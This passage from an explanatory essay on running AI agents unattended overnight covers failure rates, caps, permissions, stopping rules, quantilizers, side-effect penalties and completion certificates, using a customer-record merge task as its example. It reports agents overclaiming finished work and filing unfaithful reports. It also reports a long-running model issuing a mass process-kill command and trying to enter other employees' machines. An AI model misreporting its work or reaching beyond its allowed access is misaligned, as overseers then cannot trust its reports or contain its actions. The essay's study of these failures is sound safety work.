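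Differences between tasks could also produce the apparent fall in risk. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour, and the other half a 2% risk. Agents would complete 74% of one-hour tasks, 61% of two-hour tasks and 53% of three-hour tasks. Treating all the tasks as alike would give an estimated risk of 26% in the first hour, 18% in the second and 12% in the third, even though the risk within each task is constant. The estimate falls because the longer tasks that agents complete are mostly low-risk ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

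Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can exactly reproduce the kind of curve METR fits whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. A mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates can reproduce it too. More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether the rates are constant or rising, because the data give only one success rate for each task length.

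Repeated runs of the same task give some information about how the hazard rate changes during a run. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long one does. If the rate rises, the second hour of the long run is riskier than the first, so two short runs are safer. Zhao therefore measures the distance, in doublings of task length, between the success curve for single runs and the curve for two runs both succeeding. In his model this distance is 1/k. A distance below one doubling suggests that the hazard rate rises, and a distance above one suggests that it falls.

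He applied this to METR's records of individual runs. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling, so he found no evidence of a falling rate, though he adds that this doesn't rule one out. When he compared runs launched at different times in the older data release, which has 170 tasks, the intervals for all five leading models lay entirely below one doubling. For GPT-5, the distance was 0.30 doublings, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

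Results from the newer release, which has 228 tasks, are less clear. Zhao could make the same comparison for only five leading models, and three had intervals below one. When he used every pair of runs, nine of ten models did. But none of the ten did when he kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated their times. He could not identify the reason.

All of this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, the mix of difficulties must be the same at every length, and METR's type of curve must be right. To draw conclusions about what happens during a task, Zhao also has to assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If it doesn't, his results may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need. He suggests testing the same task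 at several lengths, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

A rising failure rate would favour a shorter time limit and a falling rate a longer one, but the variation between tasks is a more immediate concern. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who assumes that every attempt has a 50% chance of success may therefore rerun a task that this agent never completes. She would learn more from a few trials on copies of her own records than from the average for METR's tasks.

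### Controlled tests and forgotten instructions

Experimenters who build their own tasks can vary the length directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) ran nine models on four families of artificial tasks and analysed 10,664 trajectories. In one family, the agent followed a hidden chain in which inspecting each link revealed the next. In the others, it kept account balances, tracked a variable or edited a string.

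Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each model on each task family. A geometric decline, in which every extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same number, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a critical length and then fell sharply. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, followed the hidden chain correctly 100% of the time at two and four steps, 87% at eight and 13% at sixteen. A geometric decline would have predicted 76% at sixteen steps, the square of the rate at eight.

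Even where the geometric curve fits best, the failure rate may not be constant. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents that made an error rarely recovered. This agrees with Zhao's rising failure rate and goes against Hamilton's falling one, but the tasks were synthetic, and the models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by late 2026. Mittal's projections for public benchmarks are also unsound. They give 42% success at eight steps from an average step reliability of 61%, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

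Mittal also ran versions with a shortened history to test whether the decline came from the length of the text the model had to read. With the shortened history, success fell more steeply as steps were added. A harness that trims the conversation to save money may therefore make a long run less reliable, as when the midnight summary dropped the manager's instruction about dates of birth.

OpenAI found that models can lose track of instructions on long runs even when nothing has been summarized. Training against this kept its long-running model following instructions for longer, but the company gives no failure rate, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the manager writes "stop if you find an account in dispute", and the chance that the agent obeys falls evenly from 99% at ten in the evening to 79% at six in the morning. If one such account turns up at a random time, the agent has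 an 11% chance of failing to stop. A test on the first few dozen pairs would have suggested 1%.

A stop condition given only as text is thus weakest late in the run, when the agent has done the most work and nobody is awake. The manager could have the harness repeat the instruction at intervals. If the condition depends on something the harness can read directly, such as a field that marks disputed accounts, she can put the check in the software, which will apply it the same way from the first pair to the last.

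### Agents that repair their own mistakes

Compounding looks much less alarming if agents notice and fix their errors. If the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective reliability per call rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, and the chance of completing 400 calls without an uncorrected mistake rises from 67% to 96%. Over the whole night, two mistakes remain instead of 20. There is evidence that current models can recover from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

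That agents can repair their own mistakes is a good objection to multiplying step reliabilities. It is weaker against the half-life formula, because METR scores the finished task, after the agent has had its chance to make repairs. Adding an allowance for self-repair to a measured horizon therefore counts the repairs twice.

The agent also needs some sign of a mistake before it can repair it. It can try again if a merge returns an error message, but if it merges a father's record with his son's, the software reports success and the agent has no reason to check. If half of the 20 mistakes produce an error message and the agent repairs all of those, the remaining ten are all mistakes that produced no error message. The agent can't repair some mistakes even when it notices them, such as an email it has already sent.

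Attempts at repair can cause new failures. OpenAI describes how its long-running model found that many of its processes were stuck and every command hung. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. On another occasion, after a resource went missing, the model explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged both incidents low severity. A model that gives up when blocked, as OpenAI's earlier ones did, has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted. Better recovery can therefore raise the success rate but also produce failures that nobody anticipated.

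### Estimating failures that no trial has shown

A manager who runs trials on copies of her data can estimate how much her list of failures leaves out. Suppose she does 200 trial runs and sorts the failures by type. Five types recur, and another 12 appear once each. She writes a stop condition for each of the 17. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new type is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

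If any one of the 200 runs had come last, it would have shown the manager a new type of failure only if that type appeared in none of the other 199. This is true of the 12 runs with a one-off failure, which are 6% of the total. If a run can show several failures, the average number of new types in the next run is instead estimated at 0.06, and the chance of at least one is no higher than 6%. At 6% a night, the chance of meeting at least one unlisted type within ten nights is about 46%.

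The calculation excludes the common types of failure. An agent that fails often, but always in the same five ways, may need few further stop conditions. The manager is still at risk with an agent that fails rarely but differently each time, because the existing stop conditions may not cover its next failure.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the trials resemble the real night. A copy of the database has no customers who reply to emails and no invoicing program that runs at four, so failures involving either can't appear, however many trials she runs. One-hour trials won't show what happens in the seventh hour. A new model or a rewritten instruction changes the agent, so the old failure count may no longer apply.

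The result also depends on how she sorts the failures. If she decides that the 12 one-off cases are all "wrong person merged", the number of one-off types drops to zero and so does the estimate, although the agent is no safer. The count also leaves out any failures she doesn't notice. By chance, she could easily have seen anywhere from seven to 18 one-off types, which would put the estimate between 3.5% and 9%. If no trial fails, the formula gives zero, and she needs a different calculation that uses the number of clean runs to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

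The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A misspelt street name and 300 emails sent to the wrong customers each count as one type of failure, so a 6% chance of a new type could mean a 6% chance of a minor correction or of a serious privacy breach.

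## Setting limits before the task starts

A manager who can't list every possible failure can still limit the damage a failure does. A rule such as "no more than 25,000 tool calls" works the same way whether the cause is a confused agent, a broken tool or a badly worded instruction, because the harness only has to count calls. But each such limit misses some failures, and most limits also end some runs that were going well.

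### Caps on steps, time and money

The merge task needs up to 20,000 calls, so suppose the manager allows 25,000. At 2,500 calls an hour, the agent would reach that cap at eight in the morning. A cap on calls limits any failure in which the agent keeps making them, such as rereading the same pair all night or retrying a merge that always returns an error. A call that hangs doesn't add to the count, so she also needs a time limit. A spending cap covers a small number of expensive calls, such as those that send the model a very long conversation.

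None of the three caps prevents harm that occurs within a normal night's work. When the agent forgets the instruction about dates of birth at midnight, it makes its 300 wrong merges in 15,000 calls, at the usual speed and price. Caps on steps also count every call the same, so a cap of 25,000 calls would allow 25,000 emails to the wrong people. A single call, such as the kill command that OpenAI's long-running model issued, can be enough to do serious damage.

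An agent that can start other agents needs to share one cap with them. If the merge agent starts eight helpers and each gets its own limit of 25,000 calls, the helpers alone can make 200,000. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* tells builders to pass the parent agent's remaining time and budget down to its helpers, and not to assume that the software does this automatically.

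Caps save a lot of money, but tight caps also prevent some tasks from being completed. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on repairing 136 short Python programs, four times each under every condition. A cap of about twice the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used in a first attempt cut the share of repaired programs from 73.5% to 53.5%, and the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Without the cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these hopeless runs accounted for most of the tokens used. A looser cap would probably have kept more of the successful repairs and still removed much of the waste.

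Telling the agent its budget helped no more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The agent repaired 57.9% of the programs when the prompt stated the cap and 60.7% when it contained the irrelevant sentence, a difference within the range of chance. Both did better than a prompt with no added sentence, so without the irrelevant sentence for comparison, the improvement would have seemed to come from the budget message. The tasks were short and the models small, and training may change the result. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that learn to work within a stated budget and see what remains after every step. For now, it is safer to put the cap in the harness than to rely on stating it in the prompt.

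A larger token budget doesn't fix every run that falls short. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to turn a language model's abilities into a cheap, reusable tool. Some of the runs that hit the cap improved substantially when allowed to continue, but most agents still fell short of the model itself for other reasons. Of the 60 original runs, 39 ended because the agent marked its work complete. One of those agents had delivered only a partial file of 49 answers and had nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

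### Detecting a lack of progress

If an agent gets stuck at eleven, a cap may not stop it until morning. The harness can stop it sooner if it tracks progress, such as the number of pairs dealt with. The agent normally handles about 83 pairs in ten minutes, so the harness could stop the run if ten minutes pass without another pair being finished. This rule limits the time lost to loops, hung tools and endless planning. It doesn't catch the midnight fault, because wrong merges raise the count as fast as right ones. It may also stop a healthy run, for instance if the nightly backup slows the database for fifteen minutes.

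The harness can also estimate the total number of calls the run will need. Suppose that by one o'clock the agent has used 7,500 calls on 1,000 pairs, 50% more than it should have. At that rate, all 4,000 pairs will take 30,000 calls, and the run will hit its cap with about 670 pairs left. The harness could then stop the run or shrink the job seven hours before the cap would have ended it.

Another option is to ask the model at every turn how much more it needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this on recorded runs of five frontier models in four settings, including a box-pushing puzzle, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. At each turn the model either gave a range for how much more it would need or declared the task impossible. Every model in every setting underestimated more often than it overestimated. In runs that went on to fail, after 60% of the budget had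 been used, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and warnings came mostly in the last fifth. For money spent in the warehouse, simple projection of the kind described above was often about as accurate as the models.

Ending a run on a late warning is still a reasonable way to save money. A rule that stopped when the model answered "impossible" saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But Lin and colleagues measured wasted tokens, and nothing would prompt an agent that is doing harm efficiently to answer "impossible".

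### Permissions, quotas and expiring credentials

Narrow permissions limit what the agent can touch. The manager's agent can delete any of 200,000 customer records. If she lets it merge and delete only within flagged pairs, its mistakes can affect at most 8,000 records, or 4% of the database. The restriction also prevents the agent from clearing a difficult pair by merging one of the records into an unrelated customer's, even if she hasn't anticipated it. But the agent can still merge the records of a father and son whom the search has flagged, because the restriction can't prevent it from misusing an action it needs for its job.

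Permissions are also only as good as the software that applies them, as OpenAI found when its model posted to GitHub.

A quota limits how often the agent may do something nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Suppose the harness lets 1,500 emails out and holds the rest until morning, and the agent reaches the quota at one o'clock. It has sent 50 emails about wrong merges since midnight, but without the quota it would have sent 300 by six. Even in the worst case, it can't send more than 1,500 misdirected emails. When nothing goes wrong, the quota still makes 2,500 customers wait a few extra hours for their email.

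Since nobody needs these emails at night, the manager could set the quota at zero and check a random sample of the merges before she releases any emails. If 300 of the 4,000 merges are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. The check helps only if she can recognise a wrong merge.

The same quota on deletions would backfire, because any source records still in place at four could lead to double billing. Quotas therefore have to count whole units of work. Here, a unit is one pair, from the first read until the final email is sent or queued, and the harness should let the agent finish any pair it has started. Quotas on irreversible actions also fail to limit reversible ones, which can take a long time to undo in large numbers. At fifteen minutes each, undoing 300 wrong merges takes 75 hours.

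Credentials are the passwords or digital keys that let the agent into the database, and the manager can set them to expire at a certain hour. If the harness fails, so that a command keeps running after someone presses Stop or the harness restarts by mistake, the agent loses access when the credentials expire. Expiry doesn't limit what the agent does before then, and it fails if the agent can renew the credentials or find others. It can also cut the agent off between a merge and a deletion, so the credentials should outlast the other limits by a few minutes and serve only as a backstop.

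### How long to let the task run

The manager's time limit should depend on what another hour is worth. Let p be the chance that the agent finishes in the next hour, V the value of the finished task, c the cost of running the agent for an hour, h the chance of a serious accident in that hour and L the loss if one happens. She should let it continue while

p × V > c + h × L.

Suppose a customer list is worth $500 once it is completely clean, and nothing before then. The agent costs $8 an hour and has a 0.2% chance each hour of causing a $10,000 loss, so the expected cost of an extra hour is $8 + $20 = $28. If trials suggest that an agent still working at six has a 10% chance of finishing by seven, that hour is worth $50 and the user should allow it. If an agent still working at seven has only a 5% chance of finishing by eight, the next hour is worth $25 and the user should set the limit at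 seven. An extra hour breaks even when the chance of finishing within it is 5.6%.

The accident rate matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. If it is 1% an hour, the extra hour costs $108, and the agent should stop at six unless its chance of finishing by seven is above 21.6%. The evidence doesn't settle whether the accident rate rises during a run, but if it does, the limit should be even earlier.

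When partially finished work has value, the manager can set the limit by pace instead of the chance of finishing. If each pair is worth 12.5 cents, an hour at full speed produces $62.50 of value. The agent should stop when its pace drops below 224 pairs an hour, because the pairs are then worth less than the $28 hourly cost. The manager can use that pace as the threshold for the no-progress rule.

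Looking only one hour ahead can end a run too early. Suppose that at two in the morning only a few hard pairs remain, and the backup locks the database until three. The agent has no chance of finishing in the next hour, so the rule would end the run. But if it has a 60% chance of finishing in the hour after that, the first hour costs $28 and the second has an expected gain of $300 − $28 = $272, for a net expected gain of $244.

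Mathematicians who study optimal stopping know when this can't happen. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) traces the idea of a "monotone" problem to work by Chow and Robbins in the early 1960s. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021) gives the condition for its own model, which is that once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it must also call for stopping in every situation that could follow. The one-step rule is then optimal. The seller would stop at the next step whatever happened, so the value of waiting is just the value of stopping one step later, which the rule already compares with the value of stopping now.

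In the merge task, the condition holds if prospects stay unfavourable once they become so. It fails if a slow stretch comes before a productive one. If the probabilities are correct, looking only one hour ahead can err only by stopping too early. When the next hour is worth its cost, continuing is always right, because the manager can still stop an hour later. When it isn't, she should check whether a slow stretch is about to end and, if so, evaluate the next two or three hours together. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* covers such longer look-ahead rules in general.

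### Satisficers and quantilizers

The limits described so far are imposed from outside the agent. Researchers have also proposed goals that make an agent try less hard, since the strangest plans tend to come from searching hardest for a high score. These proposals assume the agent ranks its options by an explicit score, so they apply only loosely to language-model agents.

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score is at least a set threshold. The manager might ask for 3,800 of the 4,000 pairs, so that the AI has no reason to force through the 200 most doubtful ones. But a satisficer has no preference among the actions that meet the threshold, so it could clear 3,800 pairs by deleting both records in each. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, mentions the further objection that one very effective way to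 reach a threshold is to build a second agent that maximises the score.

The announcement presents a proposal by Jessica Taylor, the quantilizer, which keeps closer to familiar behaviour. It starts from a trusted distribution D, for instance the actions that people take in the same situation and how often they take them. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how common each is. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key property. If Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer picks action a, then

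Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the people. If harm is never negative, multiplying this bound by each action's harm and summing over all actions shows that expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under D.

Suppose experienced clerks have decided 1,000 pairs, and in one case a clerk deleted both records, which cost the company $200. Deleting both is the quickest way to clear a pair, so it ranks first. A maximiser would do it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 best-scoring decisions, so it would do it once in 100 times on average. The expected loss per pair is 20 cents for the clerks, $2 for the quantilizer and $200 for the maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

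*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If clerks wrongly merge fathers and sons in 1% of their decisions, the bound allows a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to do so in 10%. The harm adds up over repeated decisions, so the clerks' four double deletions over 4,000 pairs could become 40. When harm takes a sequence of actions, the factors multiply. Five calls in a row, each chosen with q = 0.1, can make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely, so one that clerks would produce once in ten million attempts could occur once in a hundred. Choosing among plans for the whole night avoids this multiplication, but it requires a trusted distribution of whole-night plans.

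Carey showed that the guarantee also depends on how the score is wrong. The guarantee is useful when the score can overrate an action without limit but can underrate it only by a limited amount. In the opposite case, plain imitation or plain maximising gives a better guarantee. He tested the method in three simulated tasks with flawed scores, including one in which a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. In all three, the maximisers exploited the score and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the guarantee applied.

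Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of any limit on how much an agent optimises. It argues that such a limit weakens the agent's planning in every situation, including those where nothing is wrong, and so reduces performance too much for the safety it adds.

### Penalties on side effects

A designer can also let an agent work at full strength on its task but penalize it for changing anything else. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this on a grid of squares. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, and a slightly longer route pushes it to a spot where it can be moved back. The reward depends only on reaching the goal and the time taken, so an ordinary learning agent takes the short route.

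Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the adjusted reward as

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference between them and β sets how much it counts. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of options:

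d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can still get from s to x and 0 if it can't, or a value in between if slow routes count for less.

A pair of customer records can be in three states: separate, merged with the source record kept, or merged with the source record deleted. Suppose the agent can undo a merge as long as the source record exists. If it does nothing, it can still reach all three states. After a deletion it can reach only one, so d is 2/3. If clearing a pair earns a reward of 1 and β is 1, the agent nets 1/3 and clears the pair. If β is 2, it would net −1/3, so it never deletes anything. Deleting an unrelated record earns no reward and incurs a penalty at any β above zero, so the agent leaves such records alone without needing a rule about them. But d is 2/3 whether the agent merges true duplicates or a father with his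 son, so a side-effect penalty doesn't catch errors in the task itself.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses reward whenever the world changes by itself. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another test, it saved a vase from falling off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and they run the comparison forward in time to catch delayed effects. This fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, letting go of the wheel would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the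 agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee while driving.

The exact measure is also impossible to compute outside toy settings. With three states per pair, the 4,000 pairs alone have 3⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a number with about 1,900 digits.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

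penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a, the scale is the total it could achieve on all the goals after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 4 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another after doing nothing, but 1 and 6 after a deletion. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 10, so with λ = 0.67 the deletion reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2.

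The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what anyone wants. In grid tests, five goals generated at random were enough to prevent side effects, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. The learning version failed a test in which the agent should leave its off-switch alone, because the effect of disabling the switch came one step too late to be included in the comparison. This version also stopped finishing its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the run, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty before weighting by λ equalled its scaling term and finishing was worth 1 − λ.

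Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language-model agents. Other models or simple checks score each proposed action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for the action and for a cautious default. The method also adjusts λ during the run:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss, from 0 to 1, is how bad the last action turned out to be, α is the average loss the user will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen targets. The guarantee covers the long-run average, however. With α at 1%, 40 wrong merges in 4,000 would be on target, and so would one catastrophe in a long enough record. It also relies on learning soon after each action whether it did harm, and in the merge task the complaints arrive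 in the morning.

### When limits end good runs

People may learn to override a tight limit. Suppose that in every 100 nights, the manager's cap stops 20 good runs and one runaway. Raising the cap is the right response to 20 of the 21 stopped runs she finds in the morning, so she will soon do it without checking. If she doubles the cap, the runaway can go on for twice as long.

She does better to ask which limit is causing the trouble. Good runs vary a great deal in time and tokens, so those caps need slack. Trials on her own data are a better guide to how much than the agent's forecasts, since Lin and colleagues found such forecasts to be optimistic. Good runs don't need to delete unflagged records, so that limit can stay strict with almost no downside.

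AWS suggests narrowing the task or dividing it among smaller agents when limits often end runs, and loosening the specification when limits never take effect. The second suggestion makes sense for a budget meant to keep spending in line with results. It is bad advice for a limit meant to contain accidents, because a quota that no good run reaches doesn't interfere with normal work and can still stop a run that goes wrong.

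Dividing the task eases the trade-off. The manager could split the 4,000 pairs into eight batches of 500, each capped at 3,125 calls. The total allowance is still 25,000 calls, but an agent stuck in a loop can use up only one batch's share. If the cap stops a batch that was going well, she loses at most an hour's work, so she has less reason to raise the cap.

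## When the agent should decide to stop: finished, stuck or unsure

Limits can end a run, but while the manager sleeps, the agent usually judges whether it has finished, whether it is stuck and whether it should ask before going on. The harness can check the first judgement fairly well, the second partly and the third hardly at all.

### Why "done" is weak evidence

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far users can trust agents' accounts of their own work. They had agents built on twelve models review sets of files in five settings, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. They then compared each final report with the log of tool calls. All the files fit within each model's context window, and seeing one line unique to a file counted as covering it. Even so, agents missed at least one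 file completely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32.4%. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work than weaker ones. Smyth and colleagues chose large, demanding sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these percentages don't apply to every task.

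They suggest that training may reward the appearance of success, because a grader who reads only a convincing summary can't tell whether the agent did the work. This matters more on long, tedious tasks, such as comparing 4,000 pairs of records, where claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it. OpenAI tried rewarding o3 for admitting that it couldn't do impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

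An agent's claim of success is some evidence that it succeeded. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that write code to control robots, and one of its three configurations succeeded in 37 of 75 attempts, or 49%. That configuration claimed success in 36 of the 37, but also in 13 of the 38 failures. A claim of success therefore raised the chance that an attempt had worked from 49% to 73% (36 of 49), but more than a quarter of the claims were false.

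Developers meet the same problem in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Often the agent had done a lot of real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the requested change never reached the right one.

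The manager can check some claims against the harness's log without using a model. Deciding a pair properly takes two reads, so 4,000 pairs take 8,000 reads. If the log contains only 7,100 reads, the agent decided at least 450 pairs without reading both records.

A person or model has to read free-text claims to check them. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector's instructions used error categories that the researchers had developed themselves, which may have helped it agree with their labels.

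### A certificate of completion

*When May an Agent Stop?* describes a method called evidence-carrying termination, in which the agent can only propose that the task is complete, and ordinary software accepts or refuses the proposal. In the merge task, it could work as follows.

1. Before the run, the manager writes a task contract. It lists every answer the agent must supply, here an outcome for each of the 4,000 pairs, along with the evidence each answer needs and the calculations the agent may use. The agent can't change the contract during the run.
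2. During the run, the harness enters every tool call in a ledger. An entry records which tool ran, which customer record it concerned, whether it succeeded and a hash of the result, which is a short code that changes if the result changes.
3. When the agent considers the work finished, it submits a certificate. For each answer, the certificate names the ledger entries that support it and the calculation that leads from them to the answer.
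4. A verifier checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, that no answer is missing, and that every cited entry exists, succeeded and concerns the right record and date.
5. The verifier then replays each calculation from the ledger. If the result differs from the agent's answer, or if any earlier check fails, it returns "continue" with a code for the reason.

The first test used small invented databases and tasks such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. It included 36 tasks that weren't used to develop the method, each with one sound version and eight faulty ones. In one faulty version, for example, an answer was missing, and in another the agent cited a tool result that didn't exist. The verifier approved none of the 288 faulty versions, while the comparison critic, a checking routine from an existing agent system, approved 252. Neither refused any of the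 sound versions.

The gap between 0 and 252 exaggerates the method's advantage. The critic settled every case with built-in shortcuts, without consulting a model. A language model that read the full record approved only 56 of the 288, though it also rejected half of the sound versions. The faults also matched the requirements that the verifier was built to enforce, so a score close to zero is unsurprising.

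In the second test, agents worked on new tasks and could continue after a refusal. The main analysis covers 22 tasks with three runs each from an incomplete starting point. Agents under the verifier stopped with an unsupported answer in none of their 66 runs, while agents under the critic and its full controller did so in 40 of 66. Including runs from a complete starting point, agents reached a supported completion in 97 of 132 runs under the verifier and 92 under the controller. The verifier therefore prevented unsupported stops without reducing supported completions relative to the controller, but 35 of its runs used up their small budget without a supported answer.

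Compared with the controller, the verifier added an average of 0.9 model turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run. If certifying each pair of customer records added as much, the night's work would cost about $10 more and take 2.6 hours longer.

All the tasks were synthetic, and the study did not measure unanticipated faults. The second test introduced three new kinds of fault, which led to no unsupported stops in 18 runs, but someone had thought of those in advance too. The verifier can only enforce what the contract requires, so a gap in the contract has the same effect as a gap in the manager's list of failures.

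Suppose her contract asks only for an outcome for each pair. An agent that forgot at midnight to compare dates of birth will still get its certificate at six, because it dealt with every pair. If the contract also requires matching dates of birth for every merge, the verifier will refuse the certificate, but by then the agent will have sent 300 emails about wrong merges. She should run the check on each pair before the agent sends that pair's email, though the check will still pass twins, who share a date of birth.

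### Stuck

When a verifier refuses a certificate, the agent may need just one more tool call, or it may have no way forward. *When May an Agent Stop?* therefore treats declaring the agent stuck as a separate decision, which requires evidence that no recovery is available. The comparison critic had no such check, so whenever it didn't approve a faulty version, it declared the agent stuck. It did this for 36 faulty versions, and the agent could have recovered in every one.

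Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts sort the failures of seven multi-agent systems. Premature stops made up 6.2% of the failures, not recognising when the task should end 12.4%, repeating completed steps 15.7%, and failing to ask for clarification 6.8%. In these systems, carrying on too long was a more common failure than stopping too soon. The figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a run goes wrong, and the models are now old.

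The failure categories may matter as much as the models. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gathered failures from published research and developers' reports on GitHub. Of the 50 it examined closely, 39 did not fit any of the 14 categories that Cemri and colleagues use.

How closely the steps are connected also affects which error is more likely. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that groups of agents were more prone to deadlock, each waiting for another, when the steps depended heavily on each other. When the steps were more loosely connected, single agents more often stopped early because they lost track of what remained as the conversation grew. The merge task has loosely connected steps, so a single agent is more likely to stop at pair 3,100 and report that it has finished than to wait forever.

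*DIG to Heal* (2026) defines these errors by events that software can observe without judging the content of the work. An early stop is a final submission made while work is still waiting, and a missing stop is a failure to submit finished work. The manager's harness can apply these definitions easily because it has a list of 4,000 pairs to mark as done. If she had told the agent to find all the duplicates itself, nobody would know how many remained, so nobody could tell an early stop from a finished job.

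A check on overall progress can miss a partial deadlock. Suppose eight agents share the pairs, and two of them each lock a record that the other needs. The other six keep working, so the group's pace only falls from about 667 pairs in ten minutes to 500. A rule that stops the run after ten minutes without a finished pair won't fire while those six are working. To catch the deadlock, the harness has to time each agent separately.

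The harness can also cause loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes infinite agentic loops, in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions without an effective limit. In one example, the code calls the model again whenever the model requests a web search, and each result makes the conversation longer. Asking the model to judge whether it is stuck doesn't fix this, because the fault is that the code relies on the model to decide when to stop.

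In a job made of many small units, being stuck on one unit shouldn't end the run. The manager could have the agent set a pair aside after three failed attempts and stop only after setting aside five in a row. If 5% of pairs fail for unrelated reasons, five in a row will fail by chance about once in 800 nights. Five straight failures are therefore much more likely to have a common cause, such as a locked database, than to be a coincidence, and trying the next pair won't help.

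### When to ask

An agent can also be able to continue but unsure whether it should. Suppose it is about to act and has probability q of being right, and a mistake would cost the company L. Acting without asking then costs (1 − q) × L on average. Asking costs c, which covers the person's time and the delay. If the person always gives the right answer, the agent should ask when
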